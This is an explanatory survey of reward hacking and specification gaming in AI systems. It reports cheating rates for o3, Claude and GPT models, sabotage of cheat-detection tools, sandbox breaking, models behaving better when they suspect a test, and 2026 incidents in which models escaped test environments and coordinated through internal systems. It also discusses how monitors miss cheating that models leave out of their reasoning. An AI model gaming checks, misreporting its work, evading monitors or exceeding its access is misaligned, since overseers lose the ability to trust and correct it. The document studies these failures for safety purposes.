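The best-known case dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. In another case, researchers trained a simulated gripper to pick up a ball, using the judgments of people watching through a camera. The gripper learned to hover in front of the ball so that it only appeared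 to hold it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collects such cases in a public list. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) writes that the simple programs of that period found their tricks "more or less by accident", and that training reinforced the tricks because they scored well.

The list shows that such failures happen outside thought experiments. But nobody can calculate their probability from it, because people add an entry when an agent does something strange and don't record the agents that did what their designers wanted. A hundred entries could come from two hundred trained agents or two million. Osei (2026) notes in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* that much of the evidence still consists of such cases, in which researchers discovered the exploit after the fact.

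### How often did o3 cheat?

Measuring how often a model cheats requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of all attempts, including honest ones. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides this for an early version of OpenAI's o3. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave the model two sets of programming and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. It had already tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and about 30% on RE-Bench, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. When asked to write a very fast program, for example, it submitted the answer that the scoring software had already computed and kept the software from measuring the running time.

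METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have prompted it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software. The two figures therefore depend on the tasks as much as on the model, and neither is a general rate of cheating for o3.

Both figures could also be too low. On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores can't go above 1, they had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When they tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five cheats in total, but both methods caught only two of them. On the other hand, METR counted as cheating some runs in which o3 looked for an answer file that did not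 exist.

METR then added different instructions to one task, ran o3 on each version 20 times, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the work | 70% |

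With 20 runs per version, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

Specification gaming did not always come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. After o3 produced one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. The agent controlling the boat, by contrast, had no concept of a race.

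METR also paid people to attempt the tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. A loophole and an incentive to use it are therefore not enough to make cheating common. How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has learned to do. METR did not reward o3 for high scores in its tests, so it thinks o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating had presumably earned a reward.

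### From cheating to sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also misbehaves in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those tricks worked. Rogero reports that learning to cheat sharply increased other misbehavior, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. When the researchers asked the model to help build a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time.

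The researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks they knew to be exploitable, so the 12% is not an estimate for released models. The experiment is important because the sabotage arose as a side effect of rewarding something else. The selection formula applies to failures that score highly, so it does not predict sabotage that nothing in the training rewarded. If this happens in ordinary training, a failure can become common without earning a high score itself.

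Further training on human ratings removed the misbehavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but much less of the other misbehavior followed. Perhaps cheating with permission teaches a model to follow instructions rather than to ignore them, as cheating without permission does. Rogero warns that the technique has known gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

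### Rates for the models of 2026

Researchers published many more rates in 2026. Rogero's survey includes METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the software company Cursor's study of Claude Opus 4.8, and the research organization Transluce's study of real programming sessions. The web page *Reward Hacking* covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, some of which used programming tasks with no honest solution. Anthropic has also monitored Claude Mythos 5.1's responses for unwanted actions.

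| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks | Attempts to cheat | About 80% of runs | Rogero |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems | Known solutions looked up instead of worked out | 63% of successes | Rogero |
| Mythos Preview on impossible programming tasks | Cheating | 37.5% of tasks | *Reward Hacking* |
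| Coding agents in real sessions | Severe lies about success, or evasion of review | Nearly 2% of sessions | Rogero |
| Mythos 5.1 under monitoring | Unwanted actions | Under 0.01% of responses | Anthropic |

The highest rate is at least 8,000 times the lowest, mostly because the researchers counted different things in different settings. On a task with no honest solution, the rate measures how often a model cheats when that is the only way to pass, but most real requests can be met honestly. The 63% is also less serious than it sounds, because looking up a published fix saves a programmer time at work and counts as cheating here only because the benchmark is supposed to measure problem-solving.

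Even at the lowest rate, 0.01%, a hundred million responses would contain 10,000 unwanted actions. Anthropic found that the unwanted actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal, and it saw no long-running deception.

Newer models seem to respond better to instructions than o3 did. Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat on the impossible tasks lowered its cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%. The same instruction lowered the older Opus 4.6's rate only from 45% to 37.5%.

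Cheating does not clearly rise or fall with capability. Rogero cites two sets of tests in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third set in which more capable models cheated less. This fits the mixed results on model size in the training experiments. One of the most capable models Rogero discusses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any other public model on METR's main set of software tasks. METR decided it could not rely on the results to measure the model's ability.

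The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when AISI asked. This is strong evidence that cheating is widespread across models, but we can't infer from it how often any of them cheats.

### What does a low rate in a test show?

Anthropic also tests whether its models stay inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from other systems. It deliberately weakens the sandbox and checks whether the model uses credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

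A model may behave better in such a test because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If, as a worst case, a model had this suspicion in 96% of sandbox scenarios and always behaved well when it did, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that it broke the rules in 78% of the scenarios it took to be real (0.031 divided by 0.04). If suspicion makes no difference and real use resembles the scenarios, the rate in real use might also be 3.1%. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and there is no evidence that the worst case is true, but the low rate is compatible with either possibility.

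A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it, using tools that examine their internal activity. By this measure, suspicion of a test affected a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of in which direction the choices changed or by how much.

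In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. On a task with an obvious trap, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

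peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single trap. Other results in the same post point the same way, however. Across a larger set of trap tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, it did exploit the flaws, and peralice's impression was that it takes advantage of weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, part of the apparent improvement is in recognizing traps.

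A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also raise the measured rate of gaming. METR points out that a model might treat its tasks as a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, and might behave better when real work is at stake. Until developers measure how suspicion affects the results of each test, a low rate is only weak evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere, and a high rate on an artificial task may overstate the danger.

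### Two incidents outside the test

In the summer of 2026, two groups of models went beyond cheating on a score and affected people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the case with the better figures. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard exercise in computer security. The model had internet access, as in all of AISI's tests of this kind at the time, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general release models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

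The other case involved OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that during safety testing in July, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to find the answers to the tests they were taking. Rogero traces the break-in to training. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

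### The defenders' reading

To people who expect strong optimization to produce failures, these cases seem to confirm their prediction. Developers did not foresee the solutions, which returned even after the developers had closed the loophole. In another example, from Rogero, the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. These cases supply evidence from AI systems for Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, which had lacked such evidence.

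Some unforeseen solutions are so odd that nobody would have planned them. Garrabrant's amplification without an adversary occurred in a released product in early 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to give the assistant a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Trained models therefore mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used their answers to train new models, which increased the mentions further.

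Still, reports of loopholes that come back have the same defect as Krakovna's list, because fixes that work go unreported. Measuring how often cheating returns after a patch would require tracking every patch, and the published cases don't include such a count.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, calling reward hacking the inevitable consequence of reducing a complicated goal to a simple score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can then earn the same score. This explains why loopholes exist, but not by itself why models use them. A search that compares only scores won't favor either of two answers with the same score, so for it to favor the fabrication, the fabrication has to score higher or be easier to find or produce.

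Osei's experiment shows how much the ease of finding a trick can matter. A simulated robot earns points when a sensor reports less dirt. It can carry the dirt to a bin, as the designer wants, or cover it with a rug. Over 20 layouts, a program that always covered the dirt scored 24.0 and one that always delivered it scored 23.9, so covering earned almost no extra reward. The trained robot still covered dirt and delivered none, because covering was easier to learn: it takes one action, while delivery takes a long sequence of them. Like the text version of the boat race, this is specification gaming without an extreme, highest-scoring solution.

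### The critics' reading

People who doubt the risk arguments can accept all of these cases and reply that the failures are mostly minor and that developers notice them and can reduce them. This reading also has good support. METR describes the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because the methods were obvious and the resulting programs usually failed in ways anyone would notice. A 2026 METR study found worse behavior, including a model that inserted code to erase evidence of how it had worked, but according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the researchers still saw no reason for alarm. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of AI companies, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its newest model remains low.

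Developers have also reduced sandbox violations from 39% to about 3%, though test awareness may account for some of the drop. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest security tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it could resume most of the work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

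Osei's robot also improved once Osei penalized the known tricks. It stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Examples of honest cleaning, which Osei added to the training at the same time, may explain part of the improvement. But the robot still ended the final run holding a piece of dirt it had picked up but not delivered, which also fools the sensor. The penalties depended on Osei knowing every way to fool the sensor, which is possible in a room of 25 squares. For larger systems, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

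This reading is weakest in claiming that developers notice the failures, because only failures that somebody noticed can enter the record. OpenAI overlooked the misuse of its own software for two months. Detection also relies heavily on what models write about their intentions. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, built a small program that caught 83% of cheats while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. When they hid the agent's written reasoning from the program, it caught 9%, and a version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. These agents cheated because researchers prompted them to, so spontaneous cheating might be easier or harder to spot. But AISI found that models often leave the cheating out of their reasoning, and this kind of detector would do badly in those cases.

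METR adds that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could make matters worse, because this training favors cheating that the monitor can't see as well as honest work. METR recommends using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the task. It also warns that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would have to look more carefully to make sure the problem was gone.

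### Which conditions do the cases meet?

The cases leave little doubt that developers' tasks contain failures nobody planned and that current models find them, which are two of the three conditions for selection. AISI's result for every model it tested is enough to support both conclusions, and METR's rates show that on some tasks the models find these failures most of the time.

The third condition, that the failures outscore acceptable behavior, holds on some tasks but not others. The boat in CoastRunners outscored human players by going in circles. On HCAST, honest work can earn full marks, which may be one reason o3 cheated in so few runs. Developers seldom publish how often a model cheated before reinforcement learning, or how much reward the cheating earned, so most recorded cases don't show how much of the cheating came from selection rather than from a habit the model already had.

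The cases don't settle how severe such failures would be. A mild cheat is usually enough to get a full score, so a more harmful one would gain nothing extra. In the OpenAI incident, the models did something much more serious after OpenAI had blocked a milder misuse, and Rogero suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or blocked from easier ways. If that is right, closing the small loopholes could make the remaining failures rarer but worse. This suggestion is based on a few incidents, again with no count of the total number of cases.

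We also can't conclude much from the absence of a catastrophe so far. If 10,000 test runs contain no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the rate under the same conditions is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still cause up to 300 catastrophes a day. The estimate also doesn't apply if the model can tell tests from real tasks, because the conditions are then different.

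## Who finds the unusual solutions, the training process or the trained model?

After OpenAI closed a channel that its models had misused in 2026, the models found another within days. They were still in training, so they may have tried many actions until one earned a reward, which training then made more common. Or they may have weighed their options during a task and picked a route that training had not rewarded. Strong optimization could produce the failure either way, but a developer's chances of catching it before release would differ between the two cases.

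### Searching during training and searching during a task

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, but the network it produces may not be. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a network may give good answers without searching, because training picked parameters that produce them.

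Training could also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this *mesa-optimization*, from a Greek word for "below", because the second search runs one level below the training process. The network's objective can then differ from the training reward. For example, an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red might search for red things instead.

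Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from an AI safety company, makes a related distinction. In *direct* optimization, a system that faces a task x compares possible actions y and takes the one with the highest estimated score R:

action = argmax_y R(x, y)

In *amortized* optimization, the system applies a rule g that it learned earlier, with parameters φ fixed by training:

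action = g_φ(x)

"Amortized" means that learning the rule takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. A direct optimizer has to work out its actions anew for each task, and it can find better ones with more time. A chess program that searches needs only the rules of the game and a lot of computing power, while one that relies on a learned rule needs millions of example games. Many systems combine the two, as people do when they drive a familiar route without thinking but plan an unfamiliar one.

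### Two routes around the same tests

Suppose the coding assistant has to make a program pass its tests. During training, it makes millions of attempts, and in a few of them it happens to edit the test file. Those attempts pass and earn the full reward, so training gradually makes editing the file a habit. After release, the assistant does this whenever a test fails, without comparing it with any alternative.

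Training can reinforce only what the model has tried. If the model would try a trick only once in ten million attempts, a training run of one million attempts will probably miss it, though the model may still generalize from similar tricks that earned reward.

Now suppose that a customer runs the tests on a separate server, which the assistant can't edit and never encountered in training. The assistant lists some options and estimates that a proper repair has a 40% chance of passing, while changing a setting so that the server skips the failing test has a 99% chance. If it ranks plans only by their chance of passing, it changes the setting. Training didn't need to reward this trick. The assistant needed only enough general knowledge to think of it and a ranking that leaves out what the customer wants. If the ranking included whether the program works, the same search would favor the repair.

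The conditions for selection therefore also apply to the model's search, which selects among plans instead of training attempts. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a model that searches can adapt to a new situation immediately, while training can correct the model only afterwards.

The two searches can also combine. If the assistant reasons its way to a trick during training and earns a reward for it, gradient descent can turn the trick into a habit. This makes it easy for training to find a trick that random variation would almost never produce.

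### When would training produce a model that searches?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a searching model when the tasks are varied. In their simplified model, optimization is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total and has to cover N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on making a network that applies x bits of search in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

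(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, and training supplies another 97.5 bits per situation, so nearly all the optimization happens in advance. With 50 situations, the best choice is x = 25, and training supplies only 7.5 bits per situation. With 100 situations, the best choice is to use all of P to make the network search.

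Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and give reasons why training might fail to produce a searcher. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which performance keeps improving, but half a search procedure may be useless. Limits on computing time per answer favor learned rules over search. Conjecture adds that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room for the repeated steps that search usually needs, although it expects this could change as networks grow or their design improves.

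### Evidence of search inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a separate program that explores future moves. The researchers studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass.

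The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's internal activity for one square with its activity from a slightly altered position, a technique called *activation patching*. If this changes the network's choice of move, the choice depended on the information stored there. Patching the square where the player's *following* move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%. A simple program could also predict that following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

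This is good evidence of looking ahead, but search also requires comparing alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

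A chess network can find the best move and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers ranked the winning move first but the network played a different one. The winning move usually began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher for the winning move than for the move it played. When the researchers weakened its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This learned preference had overridden an unusual solution that the look-ahead had found. It led to worse moves in these puzzles, but a similar habit in a coding assistant could sometimes prevent a harmful trick.

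The clearest evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by reward alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. They could read its intended route from its internal activity before it moved. In some levels, the agent planned a route, dropped it because it was blocked and planned a longer one. When they changed the internal plan, the agent's behavior changed too.

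*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar agent. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Erasing the stored paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the other stored information. The agent had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths, it solved a level 40 squares wide.

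These networks show that ordinary training can produce internal planning, but not that such planning leads to bad solutions. Both games reward exactly what the designers want, which leaves little room for loopholes.

### How far ahead do language models plan?

Language models produce text one fragment at a time, so researchers test whether a model has chosen a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it both causes the later word and shapes the words before it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model needs to have already chosen "accountant". Of the five sizes they examined closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. When the models wrote rhyming couplets,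 they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Earlier work had found a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose "rabbit" as a rhyme and wrote the line to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily researchers can overestimate how much a model plans. Ma and Rui tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line. But only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. The others went back to the word they had to rhyme with.

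Some newer models reason in hidden numerical steps instead of words. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked one such model as it answered multiple-choice questions. It spread its probability over several answers, then concentrated it on one, and in 32% of cases switched to another, usually for the better. The model compared alternatives, but only the few answers that the question supplied. If developers build stronger models this way, they will not be able to follow the search by reading the model's text.

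The models in these experiments are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the leading models may be able to do more internally than the results show. The results still suggest that a language model does most of its planning over many steps, in text that it writes and then reads back.

### Searching in text and with tools

A model that can plan only a little in one pass can plan much further by writing out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture describes this as a very basic form of direct optimization. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds it unlikely that models work out their whole line of reasoning before they begin, so some of the planning seems to happen during the writing.

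Written plans are still not a reliable record of what a model is doing. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained to play noughts and crosses that wrote out a plan to force a win and then made the best possible move. But the same text described the board incorrectly. The researchers think the model was probably responding to patterns in the prompt, not searching through future positions.

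Software can extend the search by running a model many times and keeping the best result, as in best-of-n sampling, or by letting the model revise its own attempts. In many such systems, a separate program decides what to try next. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) instead lets the model decide, giving it tools to test, edit and remember candidates but no fixed search procedure. AlphaEvolve found loopholes in mathematicians' checking programs, so a search of this general kind can find edge-case solutions without further training of the model.

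More steps don't always make the search much stronger. *OPT-BENCH* (2026) gave models up to 20 rounds to improve their solutions. Strong models used feedback to improve steadily on machine learning tasks, but on combinatorial puzzles the process often became "random search with memory". *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that models with nearly the same initial ability could reach very different final results. Some cheaper models did better than stronger ones because they refined their candidates more reliably. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's first answers alone how strongly it will search.

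A model that nobody set up to search could also become part of a search. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a thought experiment in which someone asks a text predictor with no goals for a better way to get paperclips. The model replies with a short program that prompts it for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. In the story, copies of the program improve one another until they are out of control.

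Writing the program is a plausible part of the story. It requires only the knowledge that models can carry out ideas, not a hidden motive. The later steps require the program to work, the copies to coordinate and nobody to stop them, and the post argues only that these things could happen. The story's weaker claim is more useful, that a model whose single answers are harmless can still become part of a strong search when software feeds its outputs back to it.

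### Is anything "thinking back"?

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI safety needs the attitude of security engineers, who plan for an attacker. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, thinks this attitude is wrong for training. He argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But the laws that govern training are not "thinking back", as Pope puts it, so if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat the method.

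One reply is that gradient descent isn't trying to trick anyone, but it still searches through possible programs for one that scores well. Soares argues more broadly that AI systems must withstand "intelligent searches for loopholes". A program may have a dozen flaws that don't matter in normal use, but an attacker can find and combine them all. Soares expects a powerful search to reach such strange combinations too, as in edge instantiation.

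The disagreement depends partly on what the 99% refers to. If 99% of training runs produce a good model, a developer who runs training once has a 1% risk, as Pope says. But if a developer has closed 99% of the loopholes in a task, a remaining loophole may be enough to cause a failure, since training will reinforce its use once the model tries it. This can happen without an opponent, which was Garrabrant's point about amplification.

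A model's own search is closer to what Soares describes, because the model can take the particular safeguard into account. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of the plans that would otherwise get around a rule, and each plan succeeds or fails independently. A model that can test 100 of these plans has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a model that can test 500 has a chance of over 99%. These figures apply only if the model is looking for a way around the rule.

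Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" and that security thinking would then be appropriate. Soares doesn't want developers to try to outsmart a hostile AI, and sees the field's aim as preventing hostile behavior from arising. Yudkowsky argues that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing. Both sides want to avoid creating an opponent, but they disagree about how likely training is to create one by accident, which depends on what goals trained models acquire.

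### What can a developer catch before release?

If training has reinforced a trick, the model must have used it during training, usually many times. The developer therefore has a real chance of finding the trick before release by looking through the attempts that earned the highest reward and comparing earlier and later versions of the model, and can then fix the task. This works only if someone looks and can recognize the trick.

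A trick that the model works out after release may not have appeared in training, because it may depend on a customer's server, a tool that didn't exist then, or having an hour to think instead of a minute. Conjecture concludes that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behavior without limit, while developers could in theory characterize an amortized optimizer precisely before deploying it. The claim about amortized optimizers is too optimistic for present networks. Training doesn't measure the loss on inputs it doesn't include, and a learned rule can fail on those inputs without any search, as the video game agent's did when it ran past the coin.

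A habit stored in billions of parameters is hard to inspect, but when a model searches during a task in text or through tools, the developer can use software to record its plans, limit their number and check each one before the model acts on it. These checks work less well when the written reasoning leaves out the cheating, as AISI found it often does.

The amount of search in a test therefore affects what the test can reveal. If a bad plan is as rare as the one-in-10,000 failure in the earlier example but would rank first whenever the model considered it, a test in which the model considers 10 plans will almost certainly miss it. A customer whose agents consider 100,000 plans will almost certainly get it, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

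## Are trained models outcome-maximizers or collections of learned heuristics?

A company's agents settle on a bad plan only if something ranks that plan first. In the stories of paralysed faces and flooded workshops, the AI does this ranking as an *outcome-maximizer*, a system that compares possible outcomes and acts to bring about the one it ranks highest. Training might instead produce a collection of *learned heuristics*, patterns of response that training reinforced and that don't involve comparing outcomes. A coding assistant made of such heuristics would run the tests after each change because training had strengthened that habit, without working out what would follow. If trained models are like this, much of the reasoning about extreme solutions may not apply to the systems people are building.

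### What reward does to a network

The best-known version of this objection comes from Alexander Turner, one of the researchers behind the theorems on instrumental convergence. Turner argued in 2022 that in common training algorithms, reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the network's parameters. The adjustment makes the computation that led to the rewarded action more likely to run again in similar situations. Turner thought people misunderstood this and talked as if a network likes reward and learns to seek more of it. To remove the suggestion of pleasure, Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater".

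Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens responses such as picking up trash when it sees some. Later, the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does. Turner doesn't expect it to seize the button and press it all day, because training has never reinforced the pursuit of button presses. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to pursue presses more and trash collection less, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone if its goal is to get trash into bins.

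Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching the goal of a maze, and the goal is the only red object there. An agent that pursues reward, one that heads for the goal, and one that heads for red things would all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals whose main aim is to do so.

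According to some theorems, reinforcement learning ends with the highest-scoring policy, but these theorems assume that the learner takes account of every action in every situation. Turner remarks that if this were true of people, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force everyone to travel there and take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

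Experiments support the claim that reward doesn't determine what an agent pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents trained on over 100 sequences of tasks and placed in more than 250 new environments. Salient features of the new environments drove what the agents pursued. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reports that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to try first, as it did in the text version of the boat race.

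The comparisons with living things are weaker evidence. Critics replied to Turner that human brains contain much besides reinforcement learning, so people's failure to single-mindedly pursue reward is little evidence about systems that developers train on reward. Turner also limited the argument to methods in which the network learns to act directly. This excludes systems like AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition searches for the actions with the highest expected reward.

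If Turner is right about reward, we can't infer a system's goal from its reward function, but a trained model may still be an outcome-maximizer. For example, a robot whose goal is to put as much trash in bins as possible could empty the bins and fill them again, even though its goal has nothing to do with the reward button. Training by reward alone can also produce a network that plans, as it did with the Sokoban agent.

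### Working hard or getting good marks

Turner wrote further essays that year about maximizing itself. In many designs for a safe AI, one part proposes plans, another part, the grader, scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score. Turner objects that such a system in effect searches for the grader's mistakes, because the plans the grader overrates most are among those that score highest.

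Turner compares two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. The first child would be glad to find a way to fool his mother, and he gets better at finding one as he gets cleverer. The second may have mistaken ideas about what hard work involves, but he has no reason to search for plans that exploit those mistakes. Turner concludes that a sensible agent considers a few plans based on its values and avoids lines of thought it expects to mislead it, rather than searching all possible plans for the one that scores highest on an internal grader.

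This argument directly challenges edge instantiation, which requires a search that reaches extreme cases. An agent that considers only five plans will rarely come across a one-in-10,000 failure, especially if its values keep such plans from coming to mind.

But an agent like the second child can work inside a system that behaves like the first. A company that draws 10,000 answers and keeps the one its reward model scores highest has built a plan-and-grader system, whatever the model that wrote the answers cares about. Reinforcement learning also ranks attempts by score. The main point of "Optimality is the tiger", the post about the text predictor and the paperclips, is that the danger comes from the search for high-scoring plans and can exist even if nothing involved in the search wants anything.

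Katja Grace drew a related distinction in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also from 2022. Companies have good reasons to build systems that bring about results, and in that weak sense they will build goal-directed AI. The classic arguments for catastrophe assume a *utility maximizer*, a much stronger kind of goal-directed system whose choices all serve one consistent ranking of every possible outcome. A human travel agent works towards a goal when looking for a cheap flight, but stops after finding one and doesn't try to take over the airline. Grace argues that it is unclear how strong the pressure towards goal-directedness is and how much goal-directedness is dangerous, and that the case for catastrophe depends on both.

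Grace's distinction matters mostly for how extreme the failures will be. Only something close to a utility maximizer, like the agent with the cauldron, would build extra machines for a tiny gain in its chance of success. But an assistant can edit a test file without ranking all possible worlds.

### Why might reasoning about reward spread?

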